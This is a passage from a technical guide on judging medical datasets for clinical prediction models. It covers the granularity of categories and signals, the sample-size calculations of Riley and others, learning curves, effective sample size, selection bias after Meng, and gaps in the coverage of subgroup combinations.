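RankM depends on the network that supplies the distances. Different networks gave different values but mostly ranked the datasets in the same order. The data a network was trained on mattered more. Dog breeds looked much easier to separate with features learned from a general photo collection than with features learned from a collection of wild plants and animals, while the opposite was true for birds. Cui and colleagues compare the choice of distance to expertise, since an expert easily tells apart birds that look the same to everyone else. Noise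 and low resolution could also change the order of the datasets.

They tested only everyday images and assumed one label per record, whereas PTB-XL records can have several. A low value on clinical data could also mean either that the classes are hard to separate or that the labels are wrong. The measure is probably most useful for pairs of classes. If two diagnoses have a RankM near 0.5, the features can hardly distinguish them, and the developer should find out whether sharper images, another measurement or better labels would help before collecting more of the same records.

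### Ethnicity categories and age bands

Broad categories of patients can hide poor performance, just as broad diagnoses can. Hospitals in the United States typically record both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used 418,000 emergency department visits to assess five risk scores for three outcomes in 26 specific groups. They found differences in performance that the broad categories conceal. Differences within one broad category were often larger than those between broad categories, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

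Suppose a score detects 85% of cases in Indian patients and 65% in Chinese patients, with equal numbers of cases in each group. When the two groups are combined as "Asian", it detects 75%. If it also detects 75% in White patients, comparing the broad categories shows no difference in detection.

But more specific groups are smaller, so their results vary more by chance. A sensitivity of 75% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points when measured on 400 cases and about 17 points when measured on 25. Developers should publish these margins with the results for each group.

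Specific categories can also change the model itself. *From prediction to practice* compared two models of organ damage from chemotherapy, one trained with specific ethnic groups and the other with broad ones. Overall performance was nearly identical, but the model with specific groups did better for women and for Indian and Pakistani patients, while the model with broad groups did better for men and older patients. Some groups were small, and each treatment cycle counted as a separate record, so the comparison is weak evidence for preferring either model. It does show that the choice can affect how well a model works for some patients even when average performance barely changes.

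"Other" is the least useful category. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study of four models that predicted readmission within 30 days for 112,077 patients after bowel cancer surgery. The researchers compared the rates at which different groups received a favourable prediction, and accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. The models passed for Black patients compared with White patients and failed only for "Other", which made up less than 6% of the patients and may have included people with a wrong or missing entry. A developer can't fix this by recruiting more "Other" patients, because the category doesn't show which groups they belong to.

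Even a specific category helps only if the entries are reliable. University of Michigan's *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?* reports on more than half a million people who visited emergency departments at 42 hospitals at least twice. Its senior researcher concluded that race and ethnicity data in electronic records have important limitations. A developer can run the same check by counting how many patients with several visits have the same entry each time.

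Ages lose detail when dataset makers protect privacy by replacing exact ages with bands or grouping the oldest patients together. Schwabe and colleagues note that anonymisation can remove information in this way. PTB-XL is an extreme case because it records its oldest patients' ages as 300, and nobody can recover the real ages from that code.

Wide age bands also hide differences in risk. At the invented chest-pain clinic, 20% of patients aged 70 to 84 have an infarction. Suppose the true figures are 15% at 70 to 74, 20% at 75 to 79 and 27% at 80 to 84. A model given only the band predicts 20% for everyone in it. If doctors refer patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, they will miss everyone aged 80 to 84.

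A band that crosses a clinical threshold causes another problem. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a common score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, gives one point for ages 65 to 74 and two from age 75, so nobody can calculate it for a patient whose age is recorded as "70 to 84". Dataset makers can avoid most of this loss and still protect privacy by starting new bands at 65, 75 and 85, or by calculating the score before they remove the exact age.

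### Working back from the decision

The developer can set the required level of detail by asking a clinician for the smallest difference that would change the decision, then writing that difference as a requirement for the data. For the chest-pain software, the answers might look like this.

| Kind of detail | Smallest difference that matters | What the data need | What PTB-XL has |
|---|---|---|---|
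| Signal | a 10 ms notch in the main spike | well over 200 Hz | 500 Hz |
| Label | a fresh infarction or the scar of an old one | a separate label for each | one broad class for both, with the stage noted for only some recordings |
| Patient variable | pain that began one hour ago or twelve | the time the pain began | no such column |

PTB-XL passes on the signal and falls short on the other two, which neither its 26 columns nor its 500 Hz would have revealed.

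The clinician's answer is only a first estimate, because a network may need more or less detail than the rule suggests. The developer can test this by making copies of the data at several levels of detail, training the same model on each, and noting where performance starts to fall. In the mammography experiment, a developer who looked only at medium masses would have chosen the lowest resolution, so the test should use the smallest or briefest finding the software has to detect. The developer should also repeat the training a few times at each level, because two runs on identical data can differ by as much as two levels of detail.

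Next, the developer has to check that the hospitals will supply the same level of detail. The developer can reuse the random sample of recent patients that served as a reference for age and sex, noting each record's sampling frequency, pixel size, slice thickness and level of diagnosis codes. The spread matters more than the average, because a hospital with one old machine may send a tenth of its recordings at 150 Hz.

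A model can then be tested at each level as it would be in any other group of patients. The *IKrNet* study (2025) measured the accuracy of a network that recognises the effects of certain drugs on the heartbeat at eight frequencies from 150 to 500 Hz, and compared the highest with the lowest. If a model is right 91% of the time at 500 Hz and 82% at 150 Hz, its accuracy would be nine percentage points lower for patients on the old machine. The same approach suits consumer devices. *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* reduced ECGs recorded at 1,000 Hz to 500, 250 and 125 Hz, partly to find out whether its method could work with a sensor shirt that samples at a lower frequency.

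Codes need the same check. A model trained on the American insurance claims in the kidney example may rely heavily on the code for stage 5. In the French database, only 5% of the kidney records have that code, so the model would treat many patients with advanced disease as if they had a milder form. Retraining with only the general code "chronic kidney disease" would make the two sources comparable, but the model could no longer distinguish the stages.

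If a hospital's data are coarser than the training data, the developer can reduce the training data to the same level and retrain, as long as the reduced data still meet the clinician's minimum. Enlarging the hospital's images or interpolating its signals would make its files look like the training data without adding the missing detail. If the hospital's data fall below the minimum, it needs a better device or fuller records before it can use the software, and the intended-use statement should include this requirement.

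## Judging whether the dataset is large enough

The PadChest training set has 86,460 chest X-rays, but only 306 of them show a collapsed lung, so it is small for that diagnosis. Whether a dataset is large enough also depends on how many quantities the model has to learn, how strongly the inputs predict the outcome, and how many records come from the same patient.

### The ten-events rule

Medical researchers long relied on the rule of thumb that a dataset should have at least ten events, meaning patients with the outcome, for every variable in the model. By this rule, a model with 20 variables needs at least 200 events, or 2,000 patients if 10% of them have the outcome.

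The evidence for the rule of ten events per variable is weak. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) reviewed three well-known simulation studies and found that only one supported it. Another found the serious problems at two to four events per variable, and the third found that they can persist above ten. Much of the disagreement came from simulated datasets in which the variables perfectly separated patients with the outcome from those without. Logistic regression has no finite solution for such data, and the results depended on how the researchers detected these datasets and whether they discarded them. In some of the paper's own simulations, with 6 to 10 events per variable, the model exaggerated a variable's effect by 8% on average and by 31% in the worst scenario. The total number of patients mattered as well as the number of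 events.

Dataset size should also be judged against the number of parameters, not the number of variables. A tumour grade with three levels needs two parameters, and age needs at least two if its effect isn't linear. Parameters for variables that the developer tried and dropped count too, because any of those variables could have entered the model through a chance pattern in the data.

Many studies do not meet even this rule. *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques* (Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 62 machine-learning studies, only 8% of which justified their sample size. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites another review, which rated 67% of studies at high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

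### Four minimum sizes for a risk model

*Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ten-events rule with four calculations for yes-or-no outcomes. The largest of the four results is the minimum number of patients. The developer supplies the number of parameters, *P*, the share of patients with the outcome, φ, and the expected strength of the model, given as the Cox-Snell R². This is 0 if the model fits the outcomes no better than giving everyone the average risk. Its maximum depends on φ, and is 0.48 when 10% of patients have the outcome and 0.11 when 1% do.

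Take a model with 20 parameters, an outcome in 10% of patients and an expected R² of 0.1, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. It should at least get the average risk right. To estimate φ within a margin δ, we need

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2 \varphi(1-\varphi)$$

With the recommended margin of error of 0.05, this gives 139 patients. That margin is wide for a risk of 10%, since the estimate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. A margin of one percentage point requires 3,458 patients.

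The developer also wants the individual risks to be close to the truth. A formula that van Smeden and others derived from simulations links the number of patients to the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE), the average gap between predicted and true risk:

$$n = \exp\left(\frac{-0.508 + 0.259\ln\varphi + 0.504\ln P - \ln \text{MAPE}}{0.544}\right)$$

For an average error of 5 percentage points, the result is about 520 patients. For 2 points it is about 2,800.

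The next calculation limits overfitting, which makes a model's predictions too extreme for new patients. The calibration slope measures this by comparing the predicted log-odds with the outcomes of new patients from the same population. A slope of 1 is ideal, and at 0.9 the predicted differences between patients are too large and should shrink by a tenth. If the average risk is 10%, a patient to whom such a model gives a risk of 50% really has a risk of about 45%. For a target slope *S*,

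$$n = \frac{P}{(S-1)\ln\left(1-\dfrac{R^2}{S}\right)}$$

With *S* = 0.9, this gives 1,698 patients. The formula works because the likelihood-ratio statistic, a standard measure of fit, rises by about 1 for every useless parameter. Twenty parameters therefore add about 20 points by chance. If the model's total is 200 points, a tenth of its apparent fit is due to chance, and the expected slope is 1 − 20/200 = 0.9. In our example each patient contributes about 0.118 points, so it takes 1,698 patients to reach 200.

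The last calculation finds how many patients are needed to keep the model's apparent fit on its training data close to its real fit. The two fits must differ by at most 0.05 when R² is expressed as a share of its maximum. The calculation uses the same formula with a different value of *S*, and here it gives about 780 patients.

| What the calculation controls | Target | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
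| Average risk | within 5 percentage points | 139 |
| Error in individual risks | 5 percentage points on average | 520 |
| Optimism about the model's fit | at most 0.05 | 780 |
| Overfitting | calibration slope of 0.9 | 1,698 |

The minimum is 1,698 patients, of whom about 170 have the outcome, or 8.5 per parameter. If 30% of patients had the outcome and R² were still 0.1, the minimum would be the same but there would be 25.5 events per parameter, so no fixed number of events per parameter can suit both cases. The minimum also depends heavily on the expected R². If R² is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the developer needs about 3,500 patients, so Riley and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate of R².

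### Variation between samples

A slope of 0.9 is an average over many hypothetical datasets, so the slope from a developer's single dataset may differ. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) gives an approximate formula for how much the slope varies between datasets. In our example, the formula predicts a slope between about 0.76 and 1.04 for 95% of datasets with 1,698 patients. If the slope is 0.76, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has an actual risk of about 37%.

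The overfitting formula gives a smaller sample size for models with fewer parameters, but those models are then less stable. With 5 parameters instead of 20, it gives only 425 patients, and the calibration slope ranges from about 0.62 to 1.18. Pavlou and colleagues suggest choosing the number of patients so that the slope has an 80% chance of falling between 0.85 and 1.15. In their simulations, with an AUC of 0.7 and an outcome in 10% of patients, the standard size gave a four-predictor model only a 54% chance, and reaching 80% took 2.7 times as many patients. For 18 or more predictors, the two approaches gave similar sizes.

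They also found that the overfitting formula gives too few patients when the model discriminates well. The number must increase by about 20% at an AUC of 0.8, 50% at 0.85 and 100% at 0.9. Our example has an AUC close to 0.8, so its minimum is about 2,000 patients rather than 1,698.

Even a good calibration slope doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for a particular person. With five predictors, an AUC of 0.8 and an outcome in 20% of patients, the standard sample size is 300. Pavlou and colleagues simulated many datasets like this and used each one to predict the risk of the same patient, whose true risk was 27%. The predictions varied widely. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, this patient's treatment could depend on which 300 people happened to be in the study.

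### Missing values and small groups

All these calculations assume complete patient records. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated a model with ten predictors, for which the standard minimum was 897 patients, and removed values from 10% to 60% of the records. With complete data, the slope had a 53% chance of falling between 0.9 and 1.1. When 40% to 60% of records had gaps, the chance fell below 40%. Discarding incomplete records was the worst way to handle the gaps. Another method, multiple imputation, replaces each missing value with several plausible ones. With 60% of records incomplete, a model developed using this method needed twice the minimum number of patients to be as reliable as with complete data.

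As a rough rule, Martin and colleagues divide the minimum sample size by the share of patients with complete records. If 40% of our patients have missing data, the minimum rises from 1,698 to 2,830. They prefer to simulate the planned study, because the right increase depends on the pattern of missing data and the method used to fill it in. A penalty that keeps the model's coefficients small improved the average slope, but results still varied between samples about as much as they did without the penalty.

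A dataset can also be large enough overall but include far too few patients from a subgroup. At the invented chest-pain clinic, 1% of patients are 85 or over, and 30% of those have an infarction. Estimating that 30% to within five percentage points takes 323 patients of that age. A dataset with the clinic's proportions would need 32,300 records to include that many, so deliberately recruiting older patients is much cheaper.

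If the predictors have different effects in a subgroup, the model needs extra parameters. If all 20 effects in our example can differ between men and women, the model has 41 parameters, including one for the difference in average risk, and the overfitting formula gives about 3,480 patients at the same R². A developer with only 1,698 would do better to allow just a few differences that doctors have reason to expect.

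### Learning curves and simulation

Formulas for the required sample size exist for regression, but Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, note that many machine-learning methods have none. The usual alternative is a learning curve. The developer sets some patients aside for testing, trains the model on increasingly large parts of the rest, and plots the error on both the training and the test patients.

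Zaloumis, Rajasekhar and Simpson (2025), in *How to use learning curves to evaluate the sample size*, demonstrate this on simulated data modelled on 1,043 malaria infections. The task was to predict from the activity of 5,061 genes, only five of them informative, whether a drug would clear the parasite slowly. With 20 training samples, the error rate averaged over slow and fast infections was 50%, no better than guessing. With 835, it was 14% for one type of model and 22% for the other, and both learning curves had nearly levelled off.

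The gap between the two curves helps explain a poor result. If the error is low on the training patients and high on the test patients, the model is overfitted and more patients should help. If both errors are high and close together, the model is too simple or lacks an important input, and more patients of the same kind won't help much.

A learning curve can also give a rough forecast. If the test error is 20% with 1,000 patients, 15% with 2,000 and 12.5% with 4,000, each doubling brings half the previous gain. If that pattern continues, 8,000 patients should bring the error to about 11.25%, and adding more should not bring it below 10%. Such forecasts have had mixed accuracy. The developer should repeat each step with several random subsets, because a single small subset can give an unusually high or low error. A flat curve suggests only that more data from the same source would help little.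 Records from another hospital might still improve the model's performance at that hospital.

Learning curves require data that the developer may not have yet. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) presents pmsims, software that builds the curve from artificial patients. The user enters the type of outcome, the number of useful and useless predictors, the performance expected with unlimited data, and the shortfall from that performance they would accept. The program generates datasets of various sizes, trains the chosen model on each, and tests it on a large artificial population. It finds the smallest size at which 80% of the trained models stay within the accepted shortfall. To save computing time, it fits a smooth curve to the results so far and runs most new simulations near the likely answer.

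They compared their program, pmsims, with other methods on three cases. In one, 6.3% of patients had the outcome, there were 10 predictors and the AUC was 0.82. The sample size needed for a calibration slope of at least 0.9 with high probability was 3,510 patients according to pmsims and 940 according to another simulation program by Pavlou and colleagues. Across all methods and targets, the estimates for logistic regression in this case ranged from 200 to 6,000. Developers should report the target and the assumptions along with the number, because "the dataset meets the sample size calculation" could refer to almost any sample size in that range.

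### How much more data tree-based models need

Random forests and boosted trees can learn curved relationships and combinations of variables that nobody specified in advance, but this flexibility usually requires more data. In Shamsutdinova and colleagues' comparison, machine-learning models needed on average five to ten times as many patients as logistic regression.

Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues tested tree-based models on records of 217,216 people admitted with a heart attack or threatened heart attack, 6.3% of whom died in hospital. To know each patient's true risk, they fitted a model to the real data and simulated deaths from its predictions. They trained new models on samples of various sizes. The table shows each model's average error in percentage points when the true risks came from the same type of model, the most favourable case for most models.

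| | 1,182 patients | 4,225 patients | 15,105 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target error for this size | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Logistic regression | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Boosted trees | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Random forest | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Bagged trees | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Boosting needed two to three times the recommended number of patients for the looser targets and about 3.5 times for an error of one point. Random forests and their simpler relative, bagged trees, missed the 2-point target even with more than 12 times the recommended number. This is partly because each tree predicts either death or survival, and the patient's risk is the share of trees that predict death, so when deaths are rare, many patients get a risk of exactly zero. Other ways of combining the trees might do better.

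On a second dataset, of 54,081 people with heart failure, boosting met the target errors of 3 and 2 points at the recommended sizes but missed the 1.5-point target. Those sizes were larger than for the first dataset because the researchers had based them on a regression model with 44 parameters. When they simulated deaths from a complicated model that matched none of the methods, logistic regression and boosting did about equally well, and both needed over 12 times the recommended sample size to get close to an error of 2 points.

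Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, argue the opposite, that the regression formula greatly overestimates how many records random forests and two kinds of boosted trees need. They trained these models on samples from 13 large health datasets. On one dataset of COVID-19 cases, 670 records were enough for a boosted model, while the formula gave 19,168. On a Canadian health survey, 100 records were enough, while the formula gave 3,667.

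Their definition of "enough" explains most of the difference. A model passed if it reached 85% of the AUC that the same method achieved on the full dataset, usually with 80% or 90% certainty. If the best AUC is 0.80, the target is 0.68. Random guessing gives 0.5, so a model that just reaches the target has lost 40% of the best model's advantage over guessing. They also measured only ranking, not calibration, which the regression formula is designed to protect. Their results show that a few hundred records can be enough to tell whether the inputs carry any signal, which is useful for a pilot study. Anyone who will show patients a predicted risk should plan for the larger figures.

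### Image models and pretrained networks

The overfitting formula is of little use for networks that classify images, because they have millions of parameters and training doesn't fit each one freely. Evidence on how many images they need comes from learning curves. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, trained a network to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Performance levelled off at about 60,000 images, of which about 17,000 showed disease that needed referral.

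An easier task needs fewer images. In *Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs*, Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues (2019) trained networks to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.84 with 2,000 images, 0.95 with 20,000 and 0.96 with 200,000, so the last 180,000 images raised it by only 0.01. But 20,000 X-rays may not be enough to train a network to detect a rare finding, since at PadChest's rate they would include only about 70 collapsed lungs.

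Developers usually take a network already trained on another large dataset and adjust it to their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, found that pretraining on everyday photographs barely improved final performance on large medical datasets. With only 5,000 retinal images, pretraining raised a large network's AUC by about 0.02 and hardly helped smaller ones.

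Pretraining on medical images has saved more labels. In *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2023) trained networks first on everyday photographs and then on unlabelled medical images. In a new clinical setting, these networks needed between 1% and 33% of the labelled images to match a conventionally pretrained network retrained on all of them. The range is wide because the tasks ran from skin photographs to mammograms and tissue slides. A developer can't know in advance where a new task will fall in that range, and the practical way to find out is to plot a learning curve on the first few hundred labelled images.

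With so few labels, the result depends more on which images are chosen, so the developer should repeat the fine-tuning on several random selections. If the public images used for pretraining include the test images, the test result may be too high, even if the developer kept the fine-tuning and test sets apart. A network that needs only 100 labelled images for fine-tuning still needs as many test images as any other network.

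### How many patients the test needs

The number of test patients needed depends on how precisely the developer wants to measure the model's performance. Common rules of thumb are at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without for the AUC, and 200 of each for a calibration plot. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept these as a starting point but show that a small test can be very misleading. They simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate appeared to range from about 60% to 100% across the tests.

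They recommend calculating the sample size needed to estimate each measure with the required precision, then using the largest. The table gives these sizes for our example, in which 10% of patients have the outcome and the AUC is 0.79. The figures for the slope use Pavlou and colleagues' approximation.

| Measure | Precision | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Observed events divided by expected events | 0.80 to 1.25 | 695 |
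| AUC | ±0.05 | 870 |
| Calibration slope | ±0.15 | 1,800 |
| Sensitivity, if it is 80% | ±5 percentage points | 2,460 |
| Calibration slope | ±0.10 | 4,050 |

Testing this model properly can therefore take more patients than training it. If doctors will act when the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold, Riley and colleagues add a sample size requirement for estimating net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues confirmed that a standard sample size formula for the AUC also works for tree-based models, although the formula assumes a bell-shaped spread of risks that those models often don't produce.

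Holding back a fifth of the data for testing is common but works poorly in small studies. If a study has 2,000 patients and 10% have the outcome, the test set has 400 patients, of whom 40 have the outcome, and an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Riley and colleagues' earlier paper recommends training on all the patients and using bootstrapping to estimate performance. The developer draws patients with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, repeats every model-building step on it, and measures how much worse the new model does on the original patients than on the new dataset. The developer does this a few hundred times and subtracts the average drop from the original model's performance on the patients it was trained on. The result estimates performance on similar patients, so testing the model at another hospital still requires new data.

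Measuring performance in each subgroup requires even more patients. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points, we need 62 patients with the outcome. If a minority makes up 5% of patients and 10% of them have the outcome, a random test set would need 12,400 patients to include those 62. A developer who recruits the minority separately needs 620 of its members.

### Repeated records and duplicates

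The calculations so far assume independent patients. Two ECGs from the same person resemble each other, so the second adds less information than a stranger's would. Suppose each patient has *m* records, and ρ is the correlation between two records of one patient. The average of a patient's records then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

instead of σ²/*m*. The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of records by it gives the effective sample size:

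$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With five records per patient and a within-patient correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 20,000 records from 4,000 patients are equivalent to about 6,700 independent ones. Adding more records from the same patients soon adds little information. With 100 records each, the 4,000 patients would supply 400,000 records, equivalent to about 7,900 independent ones, and the effective size can never exceed 4,000/0.5 = 8,000.

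Repeated recordings from the same patient reduce PTB-XL's effective sample size only a little. Its 21,837 recordings come from 18,885 patients, most of whom have only one. If recordings from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the dataset is equivalent to at most about 18,800 independent recordings.

Patients at the same hospital also resemble each other, because they share its catchment area, machines and habits. Even a small correlation matters when groups are large. With 2,000 patients from each of five hospitals and a correlation of 0.02 within hospitals, the design effect is 41, so the 10,000 patients give about as precise an estimate of the average across all hospitals as 240 independent patients would. Twenty patients from each of 500 hospitals would be equivalent to about 7,200 independent patients.

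Records from the same patient are more strongly correlated for some quantities than for others, so a dataset has no single effective size. A patient's sex is the same in every record, whereas an irregular heartbeat may appear in one and not the next. For training, a second recording with a new abnormality can be almost as useful as one from a new patient. The formula gives a conservative effective size for models that predict lasting traits. Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that current sample size programs do not readily handle grouped data.

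Exact copies are the extreme case, with a correlation of 1. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 different images and 1,000 of them appear twice, so the file count is 10,000. A copied image has a weight of 2, and the effective size of a weighted sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{8{,}000\times 1 + 1{,}000\times 4} = 8{,}333$$

The copies reduce the dataset's effective size below that of the 9,000 images alone. The same formula gives the effective size of a reweighted sample. If we weight the PTB-XL subset of 4,000 men and 1,000 women so that both sexes count equally, its 5,000 records have an effective size of 3,200.

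Copies do more harm if they end up in both the training and test data. With a random 80/20 split, each pair has a 32% chance of being separated, so about 320 of the 2,000 test images would also be in the training set. If the model gets all of those right by memory and 80% of the rest, its measured accuracy is 83.2% instead of 80%.

Duplicates are common when developers combine public collections and one already contains another. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, warned about such "Frankenstein datasets" in research on chest scans. Comparing file fingerprints finds only exact copies. To find resized or recompressed copies, the developer also has to search for pairs of images with nearly identical content and check the closest pairs by eye.

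### Selective inclusion and Meng's result

An archive of independent patients can still carry little information if something about the patients affected their chance of being in it. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng calculated how little information such an archive can carry.

Take a population of *N* people, each with a value *Y*, such as 1 for a patient with the outcome and 0 for one without. Let *R* be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let *f* = *n*/*N* be the share of the population in the dataset. The dataset's average is the population average of *RY* divided by the population average of *R*, which is *f*. Its error is therefore

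$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \frac{E(RY)}{f} - E(Y) = \frac{E(RY)-E(R)\,E(Y)}{f} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}$$

A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho_{R,Y}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma_Y$$

A random sample of *n*_eff people has a squared error of about σ_Y²/*n*_eff on average. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

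$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho_{R,Y}^2}$$

If a dataset covers 1% of a population of ten million and the correlation between inclusion and outcome is 0.005, its effective sample size is (0.01/0.99)/0.005², or about 400. Its 100,000 records therefore estimate the average outcome about as accurately as a random sample of 400 people.

Even a correlation of 0.005 between having the outcome and being in the dataset can noticeably bias the estimated outcome rate. If 10% of the population has the outcome, the dataset then includes 1.15% of the people with it and 0.98% of the people without it, so 11.5% of the people in the dataset have the outcome. The usual margin of error for 100,000 records is 0.2 percentage points, so a developer would be very confident in a figure that is 1.5 points too high. With random selection, the correlation would typically be about 0.0003.

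The effective size depends on the share of the population that the dataset covers, and hardly at all on the number of records. With the same correlation, 100,000 records from a country of 330 million people would be equivalent to a random sample of 12.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) shows that a very large sample can be less accurate than a small one. It compared three surveys of American adults with the official counts of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey, which recruited through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, and in May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses a week, but it had recruited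 its members much more carefully, and its estimates were reliable. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of about ten people. A correlation of only about 0.01 between whether people responded and whether they were vaccinated is enough to produce an error of that size.

Bradley and colleagues could calculate the correlation because the government had counted the vaccinations. A developer usually has no such count for the outcome, so the formula is mainly useful for testing plausible correlations. If the conclusion changes between a correlation of 0.001 and one of 0.005, the archive's size does not make that conclusion reliable.

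### From averages to trained models

Meng's result is about estimating an average, but a model learns how the outcome depends on the inputs. If inclusion in the dataset depends only on those inputs, such as age, the model can still learn the right risk at each age, provided the dataset has enough patients of that age.

If inclusion depends only on the outcome, selection multiplies the model's odds by a constant factor, as random oversampling does. In the 1% sample that factor is only 1.17, so a true risk of 10% becomes 11.5% and one of 50% becomes 54%. This bias is far less harmful than training on 400 random patients. With 20 parameters and an R² of 0.1, the overfitting formula gives a calibration slope of about 0.68 for a model trained on 400 patients. A model trained on the 100,000 selected records would have a slope close to 1 and a small, uniform error in the odds that recalibration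 can remove.

Inclusion that depends jointly on the outcome and an input is more harmful. In the earlier catheter examination example, infarctions were more common among labeled older patients than among all older patients in the study. If the labels of younger patients had no such bias, the model would overestimate how much age raises the risk, and applying the same correction to all patients could not fix that.

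The result applies to test data because accuracy and sensitivity are averages. Suppose a region has 100,000 patients with infarction, a registry includes 10% of them, and a model detects 80% of all infarctions. Obvious cases are easier to diagnose, so they are more likely to be in the registry and more likely to be detected by the model. If the registry includes 10.75% of the patients whom the model would detect and 7% of those whom it would miss, the measured sensitivity is 86%. The correlation between inclusion in the registry and detection by the model is 0.05, and the registry's 10,000 patients estimate sensitivity about as accurately as a random sample of 44.

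Developers can combine a large archive with a small random sample. They train the model on the archive, then draw patients at random from the clinic where doctors will use it and adjust the model so that its average predicted risk matches the outcome rate in that sample. For this adjustment, 400 random patients are as good as the 100,000 selected records. But only about 40 of the 400 would have the outcome, which is too few to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points. That would take about 2,460 random patients.

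## Checking combinations of class, patient group and site, and reaching a verdict

Each check so far measures only one property, so a dataset can pass them all and a model trained on it can still learn the wrong thing. Suppose a dataset contains 500 Hz ECGs from 2,000 patients. Half the patients had an infarction, half are women, and half come from a city hospital and the rest from a rural one. The imbalance ratio is 1, the Hill numbers for sex and hospital are both 2.00, the highest possible, and there are more patients than the 1,698 in the earlier sample size example. A cross-table of infarction, sex and hospital shows the problem.

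| Hospital | Men with infarction | Men without | Women with infarction | Women without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 800 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rural | 100 | 0 | 100 | 800 |

A model that predicted infarction for every man and no woman would be right for 90% of these patients. Comparing the properties two at a time would reveal that link between sex and infarction. It would miss the two empty cells, because every pair of values, such as women with infarction or women from the city, has at least 100 patients.

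### Searching for thin combinations

A cross-table of class, subgroup and site shows whether every subgroup contains all the target classes, as Schwabe and colleagues' definition of coverage requires. The table should count patients rather than recordings.

With more than a few properties, the table becomes too large to read, and software has to search it. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines a pattern as a choice of values for some properties with the others left open, such as "women from the city hospital, any diagnosis". Its coverage is the number of matching records, and the pattern is uncovered if that number is below a chosen threshold. Every narrower pattern inside an uncovered one is also uncovered, so it is enough to report the broadest uncovered patterns. For the same reason, the search can start with single properties,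 add one at a time, and stop narrowing a pattern once its count falls below the threshold.

Asudeh and colleagues tried this on US criminal records of 6,889 people, using sex, age band, race and marital status. These traits give 224 combinations, with an average of 31 people in each. Every value of each trait met the threshold of 10 people, but 65 combinations of values from two or more traits fell short, not counting those within a broader combination that also fell short. Of these 65, 19 involved only two traits. The data contained two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended several times, so a model might wrongly predict that all widowed Hispanic people will too.

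Not every gap needs filling. An expert has to rule out impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, and some real gaps do little harm. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which models learned whether a point lay inside the outline of a cat. When the researchers removed the training points around an ear, the models missed 54% of the cat's points there, compared with under 5% overall. Removing a patch far from the outline changed performance by only about 4%. In clinical data, the gap comparable to the ear is a group whose records lie close to the boundary between two diagnoses. A developer often can't identify these groups without the missing records.

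Filling the listed gaps together can take fewer new records than filling each one separately, because one record may count towards several patterns. An 85-year-old woman with an infarction at a rural hospital adds to the counts for old women, for women with infarction and for rural infarctions. In the criminal records, after ruling out implausible combinations, Asudeh and colleagues' program needed only five kinds of person to close every gap involving two traits.

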